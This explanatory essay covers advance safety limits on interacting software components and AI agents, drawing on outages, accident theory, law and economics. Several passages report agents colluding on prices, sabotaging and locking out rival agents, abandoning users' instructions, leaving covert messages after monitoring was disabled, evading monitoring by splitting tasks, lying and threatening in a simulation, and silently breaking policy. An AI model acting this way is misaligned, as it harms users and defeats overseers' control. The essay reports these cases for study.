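# Setting limits in advance on how automated software components interact

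## What components, interactions and safe limits are

Much modern software consists of automated parts, such as trading programs, cloud services, vehicle controllers, and agents built on language models, that act on one another without a person in between. Setting limits in advance means deciding what each part and the whole group may do before they run together, and building a mechanism to enforce those limits. The alternative is to wait for harm and then repair, compensate or punish.

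Two online booksellers' pricing programs show how harm can arise when no part is broken. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen followed two Amazon sellers who each offered a new copy of an out-of-print textbook and let a program set the price. Once a day, the first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's, slightly undercutting it. Some hours later, the second seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guesses that the second seller did not own a copy and needed the margin to buy one if an order came in.

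Each rule makes commercial sense on its own. But when the two programs applied their rules in turn, each daily round multiplied both prices by about 1.268 (0.9983 × 1.270589), an increase of roughly 27%. At that rate, a $135 book costs more than $23 million after 51 rounds. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 before somebody apparently noticed and the first seller's price dropped to $106.23. An engineer who examined either program by itself would have found it working as designed. Eisen points out that neither program had a sanity check on the price.

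### Components, AI agents and interactions

A component is a part of a system that acts automatically, such as a service, a trading program, a vehicle controller or one of the booksellers' pricing programs. An AI agent is a component in which a language model works in a loop. As Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, the agent plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. A surrounding program, the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. Words like "plan" describe the pattern of the output, without any claim about whether the model understands. The loop lets an agent change course when a step fails, but also makes the agent much harder to predict than a pricing rule that consists of one multiplication.

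Two components interact when the behaviour of one depends on what the other has done. They can interact through a direct request, a message, or a file that both can read and write. The booksellers' programs interacted by reading each other's public prices, without exchanging messages.

Shared files can carry errors in the same way. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a summary of the Gradient Institute's work, describes a public experiment in which one agent referred to a contact list that did not exist and asked a second agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that a real list had existed and become corrupted, and put all their effort into recovering it, even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed. One agent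 did make a mistake at the start, but the shared file spread it to the whole group.

Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that by mid-2026 most industry sectors had commercial agents but few organisations deliberately connected them. The exception was coding tools that start worker agents for sub-tasks. In 2025, the research firm Gartner forecast that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%, according to *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026).

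### Safe limits, and an insurer as example

A safe limit is a checkable boundary on what a component or group of components may do. For example, "no copy above $500" qualifies, but "prices should stay reasonable" is too vague to check. A limit is set in advance if people choose it before the components run together.

Reid and colleagues mention claims processing as a typical case of several agents under one organisation's control. The running example here is an imaginary insurer, with invented figures. A triage agent sorts each incoming claim by type and urgency. An assessment agent examines the documents and decides how much the insurer owes. A payment agent then sends a request to a shared payment service, which moves the money. The insurer sets a limit of $10,000 per payment, and the payment service can handle 100 requests per second.

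The $10,000 limit applies to a single payment, so a program can check it by reading one number. However, two payments of $6,000 on the same claim would both pass. The limit of 100 requests per second applies to a group's combined requests. Suppose a hailstorm brings in thousands of claims and the insurer starts 50 copies of the payment agent, each sending three requests per second. Together they send 150 requests per second, and no copy can detect the overload by counting its own requests.

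### Perrow's two conditions

Adding components makes such combinations harder to foresee. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents on that difficulty after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He identified interactive complexity and tight coupling as two properties that together make a system prone to what he called system accidents or normal accidents. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for unplanned interactions between parts, which produce sequences of events that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling, in the same paper, means that the parts depend on one another so closely that a change in one quickly alters the others.

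The two properties vary independently, as examples from Perrow's encyclopedia entry show:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

Perrow's entry *Accidents, Normal* compares a dam, a university and a nuclear plant. A dam can fail disastrously, but engineers can understand the failure. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it has slack, since a substitute can teach a class and a dean can retract a bad decision. A nuclear plant has obscure interactions and leaves no time to work them out. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Three of them had happened before, and operators would have handled any one of the four easily. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

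Both properties appear in the October 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the programs that maintain the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other services rely on. Several copies of an updating program, the DNS Enactor, apply successive address plans. Each copy checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in force. On the night of October 19, one copy ran unusually slowly. Meanwhile, a second copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy, whose check was now out of date, then wrote its old plan over the new one. The second copy deleted that plan because it was old, which removed every address for the database in the region.

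Tight coupling then prolonged the outage. Engineers had restored the address records within three hours, but the system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost track of many of them while the database was unreachable. It tried to re-register so many at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Later, load balancers took healthy machines out of service because the machines' network settings had not yet arrived. The event lasted more than fourteen hours. AWS calls the cause a latent race condition, meaning a design defect that shows only under particular timing. The defect was in how the copies' actions could interleave, and each copy followed its procedure. The remedies AWS announced include a cap on how much capacity one load balancer may remove when health checks fail, which is a safe limit as defined above.

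Perrow concluded that society should abandon, scale back or completely redesign any system that is complex, tightly coupled and capable of catastrophe, because trying harder will not prevent the eventual accident. Dulac and colleagues consider this too pessimistic. They agree with Perrow that redundancy (duplicate parts and backup devices) adds complexity, but argue that he treats it as the only engineering remedy. The AWS outage supports the point about complexity, since AWS ran several Enactors for resilience and a race between two of them caused the outage. But engineers can also remove hazards, simplify systems or decouple their parts. Dulac and colleagues give the example of air traffic control, which divides the sky into sectors with controlled hand-offs and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake in time.

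The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) himself recommends building systems from modules so that a failure in one does not spread to the next. He also concedes in his encyclopedia entry that the computer failures of the year 2000 stayed isolated, and that the world turned out to be less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

### Leveson: safety as constraint

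Perrow's accidents begin with failures, usually small ones, but the booksellers' programs had none. The engineer Nancy Leveson has given the fullest account of accidents that happen without a failure. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) distinguishes reliability from safety, which engineers often confuse. Reliability is the probability that a part meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can produce its chemicals very reliably while releasing toxins into the neighbourhood.

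Her clearest case is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost during its descent. When the landing legs unfolded, they generated spurious signals, as expected. The onboard software treated those signals as proof of touchdown and shut down the engines while the craft was still above the surface. The legs and the software both met their requirements, so better parts would not have helped. Neither would a backup computer running the same software, because it would have interpreted the signals the same way.

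Leveson therefore treats safety as a matter of control. Designers identify constraints on the whole system and then assign parts of the system to enforce them. The lander's constraint was that it must not hit the surface with more than a certain force. Constraints limit how a system may pursue its mission, which is the reason it exists. The insurer's mission is to pay valid claims, and the $10,000 limit constrains how it may do so. A payment agent that carries out every request promptly and accurately is reliable, but it will still exceed that limit and send $120,000 if the assessment agent has misplaced a decimal point.

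Controls can be passive or active. Leveson illustrates the difference with a high-power outlet behind a door. A passive control works just by being in place, as when the circuit runs through the door and opening the door cuts the power. An active control needs a sensor to detect the open door and a controller to shut off the power, and each step must succeed before someone touches the outlet. Active controls are more flexible and work over distance, but they can fail in more ways.

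Designers can limit a harmful outcome without foreseeing every interaction that could cause it. Dulac and colleagues give the example of lifeboats, which a shipbuilder can provide without predicting every cause of sinking. A price ceiling would likewise have stopped the booksellers' spiral whatever had set it off. The argument is weaker for limits on causes, because to set those, someone has to foresee the route to harm. Leveson's method of hazard analysis is meant to find such routes. Constraints can also conflict. For example, a train's doors must stay shut unless the train has stopped at a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency.

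### How a limit binds

Once the insurer has chosen its $10,000 limit, it can give the limit force through an instruction, a constraint or a sanction.

An instruction tells the component what to do and relies on it to comply. The insurer could forbid payments above $10,000 in the payment agent's prompt, the text that the model receives before it starts work. Developers use instructions widely because they take almost no effort to add. *ContextCov* (2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public code repositories that contain rule files for coding agents, and warns that agents can break such rules when they clash with the local context or when a long context weakens their effect.

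Instructions change how agents behave but don't guarantee compliance. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that agents broke organisational policy in 286 of 300 risky cases (95.3%) when the rules were not in the prompt, and in 122 (40.7%) when they were. The tests withheld specific facts that the agents needed to apply the rules, so some of the remaining violations probably reflect missing information more than disobedience, although the limit still failed for anyone relying on it.

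The operator may also never learn of the breach. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied agents on a simulated airline service desk whose booking tools carry out any well-formed request, including cancellations that the written policy forbids. With gpt-4o-mini, a small, old model, 78% of failures left the database wrong without any error message. The stronger gpt-5.2 also attempted forbidden changes.

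A constraint makes it impossible to breach a limit. The payment service refuses every request above $10,000, whatever the reason for it. Researchers who study rules for groups of software agents call this regimentation. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) observes that it reduces the agents' autonomy. *Governing Governance* (2017) adds that someone must be able to build the constraint, and that it leaves no room for justified exceptions, such as a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency. The insurer's payment service would likewise refuse a valid claim for $12,000. A constraint is also limited by the information available to it. The payment service can read the amount of a payment but cannot tell from it whether the claim is honest.

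A sanction is a published consequence for breaching a limit. The limit is set in advance, but an agent can still breach it and face the consequence afterwards. The insurer might suspend an agent that has overpaid, or charge the company that supplied it. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) describes such enforcement as a response to the difficulty of blocking every forbidden action beforehand. Sanctions work only if breaches are detected.

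Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared instructions with sanctions in simulated markets, where pairs of language-model firms chose how much to produce. Prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reliably reduce it. Under public rules with automatic penalties, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%, with 90 runs in each condition. Penalties could influence the simulated firms because they were seeking profit. The insurer's payment agent has no profit to lose, and Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and liability do not deter software whose identity is transient. A sanction for overpayment would have to fall on the people who built or deployed the agent.

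## The case for setting limits in advance, and the case against

Before a limit can prevent anything, somebody has to choose it and build the mechanism that enforces it. They also have to accept that it will sometimes stop a harmless action. An owner can instead let the components run and pay for repairs or compensation when something goes wrong. Supporters of advance limits point to the speed of automated components, how they behave in groups, the incentives of their owners, the difficulty of making changes late and the number of times a machine repeats one decision.

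### Speed and foresight

Suppose a hailstorm brings the insurer 3,000 claims, and a misplaced decimal point turns each $900 payment into $9,000. Every request stays under the $10,000 limit. Within thirty seconds, the payment service has sent all 3,000 payments and overpaid by $24.3 million. An employee who receives an alert can start recovering the money but cannot stop the payments. Only an automatic mechanism can interrupt a failure that takes seconds, and somebody has to choose its threshold beforehand. A similar problem occurred in financial markets during the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour.

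This argument applies only to fast failures. The booksellers' prices rose by about 27% a day, so an employee who checked once a week would have caught the error when the book was at roughly five times its proper price, before it did much harm. Human review works better than a fixed limit for slow interactions, because a reviewer can consider circumstances that nobody wrote down.

Choosing a threshold beforehand also requires some idea of what will go wrong. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* argues that nobody can design a legal framework for agents from scratch, because nobody can foresee every complication. It recommends starting from agency law, the existing law on people who act on someone else's behalf, and updating it as problems appear.

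A recent incident shows that designers can fail to foresee how agents will interact. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes how agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they left messages for one another in the names of files in an internal software store. OpenAI cleared this message board without noticing it, and the agents eventually set it up again. To forbid communication in advance, a designer would have had to list every place where an agent could leave text.

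A limit on an outcome, such as a cap on the insurer's total payments per hour, needs less foresight, as the lifeboat example showed, so Hyperdimensional's objection is stronger against a complete legal code than against such a cap. Agency law has its own timing problem, because courts learn from cases, which begin only after harm has occurred.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, suggests that governments write rules and also build institutions that can generate them. One of her examples is a register of autonomous agents. Governments can set up a register without predicting how agents will misbehave, and regulators could use it to find out whom to contact once they need a new rule.

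### Safe parts and unsafe groups

Limits on groups may be needed even if every component is safe. Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems, argues that many safety properties of individual components do not carry over to the group. For example, a group can be unwilling to accept correction even when every member is willing. It can also have a dangerous ability that no member has alone.

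Anderson's clearest case is an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group known as GTG-1002 split the campaign into tasks that each looked harmless and had separate copies of Anthropic's Claude model carry them out. Dividing the work this way defeated Anthropic's monitoring. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, conclude that testing agents singly gives false assurance about groups. They compare trusting unregulated agents to hoping that thousands of ships will organise safe shipping lanes by themselves.

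The attack on Hugging Face is weaker evidence for the same claim, because the individual agents were not clearly safe to begin with. Anderson notes that OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for those tests and used models with fewer refusals. He adds that an agent would probably not have found the messages unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Still, the group seems to have made matters worse, since some agents cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue.

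A controlled experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) isolates the effect of the group better. Researchers gave four agents a choice between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents had favoured the wrong option, while the facts that only one agent had favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running the Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models only 17% to 36%. The test measures accuracy, not safety, but it shows that a group can fail at a task each member could do alone if given all the facts.

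### A queue, a market and a turf war

Anthropic's researchers also asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents soon wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted only 117 jobs. Requesting a slot more often can help a single agent, but the queue breaks down when every agent does it.

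Such floods are more likely because the agents are alike. Agents that share a model and a context tend to choose the same action, even when they have countless options. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of shared code the same name. When one agent makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too.

Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents could agree on protocols might prevent failures like the flooded queue. But agents that can communicate may also collude, as some did in a pricing experiment. Three to eight agents sold goods that they bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In a single round of this set-up, known as Bertrand competition, economic theory predicts that sellers of identical goods will undercut one another until the price is close to cost. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately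 and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

When the researchers removed every direct channel between the agents, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Identical prices can result from hard competition as well as collusion, and the difference is in how far the price stays above cost. Anthropic classes the result as collusion. If that is right, a ban on private messages would not have prevented it.

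A third experiment put agents in direct conflict. Three copies of one model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), were told to convert the same Python program on a fourth machine, each to a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model and observed the agents for four hours.

The agents soon treated one another's changes as deliberate obstruction and began sabotaging each other, whichever model they ran. They locked rivals out of the shared machine, shut down rivals' programs and disguised their own. Anthropic sorted the endings into four types: force, in which one agent shut out the rest; passivity, in which all but one gave up; truce, in which all agreed to a settlement; and no settlement.

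| Model | How the conflicts ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all, with dozens of episodes unresolved |
| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, in some runs by a lockout that gave way to a truce |
| Mythos 5 | Truce in 98% of episodes, in some runs after an initial lockout |

A truce did not always give the owners what they had asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a performance contest between the languages. In one, the losing agents handed over the program and abandoned their own users' instructions, although no user had agreed to a contest. Tighter permissions would have prevented much of the sabotage, because agents had enough authority over the shared machine to remove one another. But they would not have settled which language to use, because that required someone to notice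 that three people had given incompatible orders.

Telling agents how to organise themselves did little good in a fourth experiment, in which groups of 10 to 80 agents spent twelve hours building a text-based game. The games were bad whether the prompt told the agents to form teams, specified which teams to form, or made one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

The choice of model made more difference than the role prompts. In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of theirs, largely by avoiding one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still completed most of their changes. But the role prompts were only instructions, so their weak effect is little evidence of how an enforced limit would have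 performed.

All these groups ran Claude models, typically copies of a single one. Such simulations can show that a failure is possible even when no component is broken or malicious, and they allow a fair comparison between models, but they don't measure how often the failure occurs in commercial use. Anthropic expects agents with different backgrounds and developers to act less alike, so a mixed group might be slower to flood a queue. Copies may also agree to truces more easily because they reason similarly, so the 98% truce rate might not hold in a mixed group. The results apply most directly to an owner who runs many copies of one model, such as the insurer with its 50 payment agents.

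### Better training as an alternative

Mythos 5's results give some support to the view that better-trained agents will coordinate without imposed rules. Its agents were also the best at handling a dishonest source. In that experiment, an agent chose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. As that rate increased, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

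Letting agents organise themselves can also have direct benefits. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Agents that worked alone on assigned sections found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. About half of the flaws the group found were outside those sections, and inside them the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so agents confined to their own sections would have missed most of what the group found.

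Anthropic nevertheless rejects the idea that coordination emerges from greater intelligence or from the good behaviour of individual agents. Mythos agents often locked their rivals out before making peace, and more capable agents can take forceful action faster. Training can also replace one failure with another. Anderson reports that Anthropic trained Claude to run businesses and resist hostile agents. Claude then lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending businesses. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

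Better training therefore reduces the need for limits, and the experiments give good reason to pursue it. But a developer can train only its own models, and its customers' agents will also interact with agents that run on other developers' models.

### What an owner gains from restraint

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning of whales. Ninety turn back and catch nothing. The other ten carry on and return with a catch, so fewer captains may turn back next time. Bariach and Law expect well-behaved agents to face the same disadvantage in what they call a digital state of nature, where no fines or reputations restrain the others. They still want developers to train safe agents, but with equal investment in the conditions under which agents interact.

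A firm that shares a service with others gains nothing by holding back on its own. Suppose ten firms share a service that can handle 100 requests per second and discards any excess at random. If each firm sends ten requests per second, all of them get through. If one firm doubles its rate while the rest hold steady, it gets about 18 through and each of the others gets about nine. If the other nine have already doubled, a firm that holds back gets only about five through, and doubling brings it back to ten. Each firm therefore does better by sending more, whatever the others do. When all ten double, each gets the same ten through as before but pays for twice the traffic.

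Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz see a clear long-term commercial incentive for a safety-first approach. That may be true of the ten firms as a group, but each firm still gains by being the only one that does not put safety first. An owner who runs all the components does not gain in this way, because that owner bears all the harm from congestion. Many owners are in that position for now, since Reid and colleagues found few organisations that deliberately connect their agents.

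Courts can change an owner's calculation by making it pay for the harm it causes. The economist Steven Shavell worked out when such liability is enough and when safety regulation, which sets requirements before anyone acts, does better. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations:

- whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk
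- whether the party could pay in full for the harm
- whether the party might escape a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to administer

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) puts the core of this comparison into mathematics. A party spends *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as spending rises. An accident does harm *h*. Society does best when the party minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

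*x* + *p*(*x*) · *h*

Under liability, the party considers only what it expects to pay. If *q* is the probability of a lawsuit after an accident and *y* is the value of the party's assets, it minimises:

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*)

The last term means that the party cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a firm could do $10 million of harm, and the probability of an accident is $1,000 divided by the firm's spending on care. The socially best spending is $100,000, which leaves a 1% chance of an accident. If the firm owns only $2 million and has an even chance of escaping a lawsuit, an accident costs it $1 million on average. It then spends only about $31,600 on care, and the chance of an accident rises to 3.2%.

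Regulation avoids this weakness by requiring a level of care, but the regulator in Shavell's model cannot see how much harm each party might do, so it has to impose the same requirement on all of them. If the average potential harm is $10 million, the best uniform requirement is spending $100,000 on care. A firm that could do only $400,000 of harm must then spend five times its ideal $20,000, while one that could do $40 million may spend only half its ideal $200,000.

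Shavell concludes that regulation is better than liability when the parties' assets or their chance of being sued is low enough, or when they pose similar risks, and that liability is better otherwise. Using both is generally better still, because the regulator can set a lower requirement and leave liability to push the riskier parties beyond it. The combination has no advantage when the threat of liability is so weak that only regulation affects what parties do, or when liability already makes them bear the full cost.

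AI agents can make lawsuits difficult. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) predicts that billions of agents will merge, split and dissolve at machine speed, so a court will first have to identify which AI did the harm. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's observation that sometimes no identifiable human bears responsibility for what an agent does. In Shavell's terms, both describe a low *q*, which favours limits set in advance. A uniform limit also works well where components pose similar risks, as when many payment agents call one service, but it would work badly across bookshops, hospitals and banks, where the risks differ.

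Each owner knows its own agent best, which favors liability, but the operator of a shared service may be the only one who can see the combined traffic, which favors setting limits in advance. Some of these conditions could change. CLS Blue Sky Blog compares the problem with one that corporations solved by giving a large enterprise a registered name and assets that a claimant can reach. A similar arrangement for agents would raise both *q* and *y* and strengthen the case for liability.

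### Who writes the limits

A firm that helps write a requirement can choose one it already meets and leave its competitors to catch up. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) finds that new technologies, from the printing press to ChatGPT, have repeatedly provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation. Dickinson argues that the resulting laws entrench established firms, suppress experimentation and replace long-standing legal principles with brittle special rules.

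Without public rules, though, agents would still have to follow private ones. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) thinks it likely that a few platforms will govern their own agents tightly and that nobody will be able to settle disputes between platforms. Baronchelli prefers an arrangement, modelled on markets, in which different institutions hold different powers. The test is whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put things right.

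Reliance on the courts can discourage newcomers too. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that firms cannot predict lawsuits because courts make mistakes, and that this risk deters entry and innovation. Safety standards that the state sets in advance can reduce the risk if compliance lowers a firm's penalties or, in some situations, protects it from liability altogether.

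Dickinson's warning applies more to limits such as a long certification process, which can keep a small firm out of the market, than to a cap on requests per second, which costs the firm almost nothing to obey.

### Early limits and late ones

Each component built around an interface makes the interface harder to change. If every organisation's agents deal directly with every other's, ten organisations have 45 connections and a thousand have 499,500. A limit that requires changes at both ends of a connection is therefore much easier to introduce early.

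In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that society can most easily control a technology when it is new, but that nobody yet knows enough about its harmful effects to justify control. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). More study at the outset may not help much because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, young technologies keep changing and their effects become evident only after people deploy them at scale.

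An early standard can lock in a poor design. If a standards body had based rules on the Opus 4.6 agents in Anthropic's game experiment, it might have focused on their failure to combine their work. Sonnet 5 agents largely overcame that problem, and the rules might then have restricted the file sharing that these agents handled well.

Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often cite the dilemma without engaging with the remedies. Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer technologies that they can correct later, to keep several options open, to choose designs that tolerate error and to manage entrenchment. Many small units leave more options open than a few large ones. Genus and Stirling add that knowledge of similar past decisions can help to avoid big mistakes even without experience of the new technology. AI agents are new,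 but engineers have known about overloaded queues since the early internet's congestion collapse.

For the insurer, this advice means treating the payment checkpoint and the dollar limit as separate decisions. Changing a limit from $10,000 to $15,000 takes a minute if every payment already passes through one checkpoint. Creating that checkpoint could take months if dozens of agents have been paying suppliers through separate routes for years. The insurer therefore has good reason to build it early and to treat the first limit as provisional.

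### Rules that machines apply millions of times

Whether to write a precise rule depends partly on cost. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow compares rules with standards. Lawmakers set the content of a rule before anyone acts, as in "drive no faster than 55 miles per hour". A standard, in the legal sense, gets its content afterwards, when a judge decides whether somebody drove with "reasonable care". According to Kaplow, rules usually cost more to create, because lawmakers have to work out the answer in advance. Standards usually cost more to use, because each person has to guess what they require and each judge has to decide again. People are also more likely to comply with a rule when they can learn cheaply how it applies to them.

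Frequent decisions therefore favour rules. Suppose a rule costs $200,000 more to write than a standard but saves one cent each time it is applied. The rule breaks even after 20 million applications. An office that makes 100 decisions a day would take almost 550 years to get there. The insurer's payment service, at 100 decisions per second, would take a little over two days, and a service that makes 1,000 per second would take less than six hours.

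The break-even time depends heavily on how much the rule saves per decision. A language model can apply a vague standard far more cheaply than a lawyer can, so a rule may save little. If it saves only a hundredth of a cent per decision, breaking even at 1,000 decisions per second takes 23 days. Errors matter more, because their cost also grows with each decision. If a rule blocks one valid payment in 5,000 that case-by-case judgment would have allowed, and each mistake costs $100 to correct, errors cost an average of two cents per decision. That is twice the original saving, so the insurer loses money however long it uses the rule.

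A more detailed rule can reduce such errors. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how precise a law is from when lawmakers or judges decide its content. The insurer could set different ceilings for cars, houses and medical bills and still set them all in advance.

People who know a limit can also stay just below it. A dishonest claimant who learns of the $10,000 limit can ask for $9,999. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) raises the possibility that companies will build agents that excel at finding loopholes in regulations. Anthropic's pricing agents kept matching prices after they lost their private channel, which suggests that a component can easily satisfy a narrow prohibition while defeating its purpose.

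Designers can make a limit harder to game by applying it to the quantity that matters, such as the total money leaving the account, rather than to a proxy. They can also back the rule with a standard, for example by letting an employee investigate any pattern of claims that seems designed to stay below the ceiling. Flexible arrangements are no safer from manipulation. In the Mythos 5 episode that ended in a contest between languages, nobody had fixed the criteria before the dispute began, so the agents negotiated them. This allowed the agent working in Rust to look for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. Its reasoning included a warning to avoid being seen as "metric shopping".

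## Interface contracts between components

Suppose the insurer's triage agent passes on a $900 claim as 90,000 because it counts in cents, and the assessment agent reads the number as dollars. Each agent follows its own instructions, but they use different units. An interface contract helps prevent such errors by stating what a component may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. Engineers can then check whether one component's guarantees satisfy another's assumptions before the two run together.

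Interface contracts come from programming. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, presented them as a way to make software more reliable. Each routine has preconditions, which its caller must meet, and postconditions, which the routine must deliver. For example, a square-root routine may require a non-negative number and deliver a result whose square is that number. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by contract*, add invariants, which are conditions that must stay true throughout.

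### Assumptions and guarantees

For systems of many components, engineers usually write a contract as a pair, *C* = (*A*, *G*). A behaviour here means the full record of one run, with every message in and out. *A* is the set of behaviours in which the surroundings do what the component needs. *G* is the set in which the component does what it should. A component *M* satisfies the contract if each of its behaviours lies in *G* or outside *A*:

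behaviours of *M* ⊆ *G* ∪ (everything outside *A*)

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give the example of an agent that issues refunds. The agent's contract has an assumption, that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and a guarantee, that the agent refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service supplies bad information and the agent then refunds too much, the agent has not broken its contract, so an investigator should look at the service. Xiao and colleagues also built ContrAgent, a system that enforces such contracts while an agent runs.

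A contract can be inconsistent or incompatible. It is inconsistent if no component could satisfy it, as when the assessment agent must decide every claim within a minute and wait for an employee's approval the next day. It is incompatible if no surroundings could meet its assumptions, as when the agent requires a signed document from every claimant but accepts no attachments. Every component trivially satisfies an incompatible contract, because all the component's behaviours lie outside *A*. A supplier could therefore meet any guarantee by adding enough assumptions, so a buyer should read the assumptions as carefully as the guarantees.

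One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. To compare two contracts, engineers first put each into saturated form, which means adding every behaviour outside *A* to *G*. This does not change which components satisfy the contract. As *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) defines it, *C*₂ then refines *C*₁ if:

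*A*₂ ⊇ *A*₁ and *G*₂ ⊆ *G*₁

The insurer can replace a component without changing the components it interacts with if the new contract refines the old one. Suppose the present assessment agent accepts claims in English and decides within a day. A new agent that accepts English and French and decides within an hour refines the old contract. An agent that decides within a minute but needs typed documents does not refine it, because it couldn't process some claims that the present agent can.

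*A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) points out that a program can verify a refinement only if it can decide whether one set of behaviours contains another. A program can decide this for a requirement such as "all five fields are filled in", but not for "the agent assesses claims fairly".

### Named fields in place of free text

Reid and colleagues recommend a structured handoff, in which one agent passes data to another in a fixed set of named fields. Their version for claims triage has five fields: a claim number, a policy number, the incident date, the amount claimed and a list of supporting documents. Before the assessment agent starts, a program can confirm that every field is present and in the right form, and can log the data at the same point. If the triage agent described each claim in prose instead, an ordinary program could not reliably check the description against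 the assessment agent's assumptions.

Reid and colleagues illustrate the difference between free-text messages and named fields with a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends the booking agent a sentence that accurately repeats the request but leaves out where the contractor is. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive based at head office and books a business-class seat on a flight from the wrong airport. With named fields, the fields for departure airport and cabin class would be visibly empty, and the booking agent would stop and ask.

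Failures of this sort seem to be common. One study that Reid and colleagues cite attributed about a third of failures in multi-agent systems to miscoordination, such as withholding information or not asking for clarification. Another looked at a chain of three agents that planned, carried out and criticised a task. A flawed plan at the first step was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. Neither finding shows how many failures would have been prevented by named fields. Named fields can catch a missing amount, but they would not catch $9,000 entered in place of $900, because both are valid numbers.

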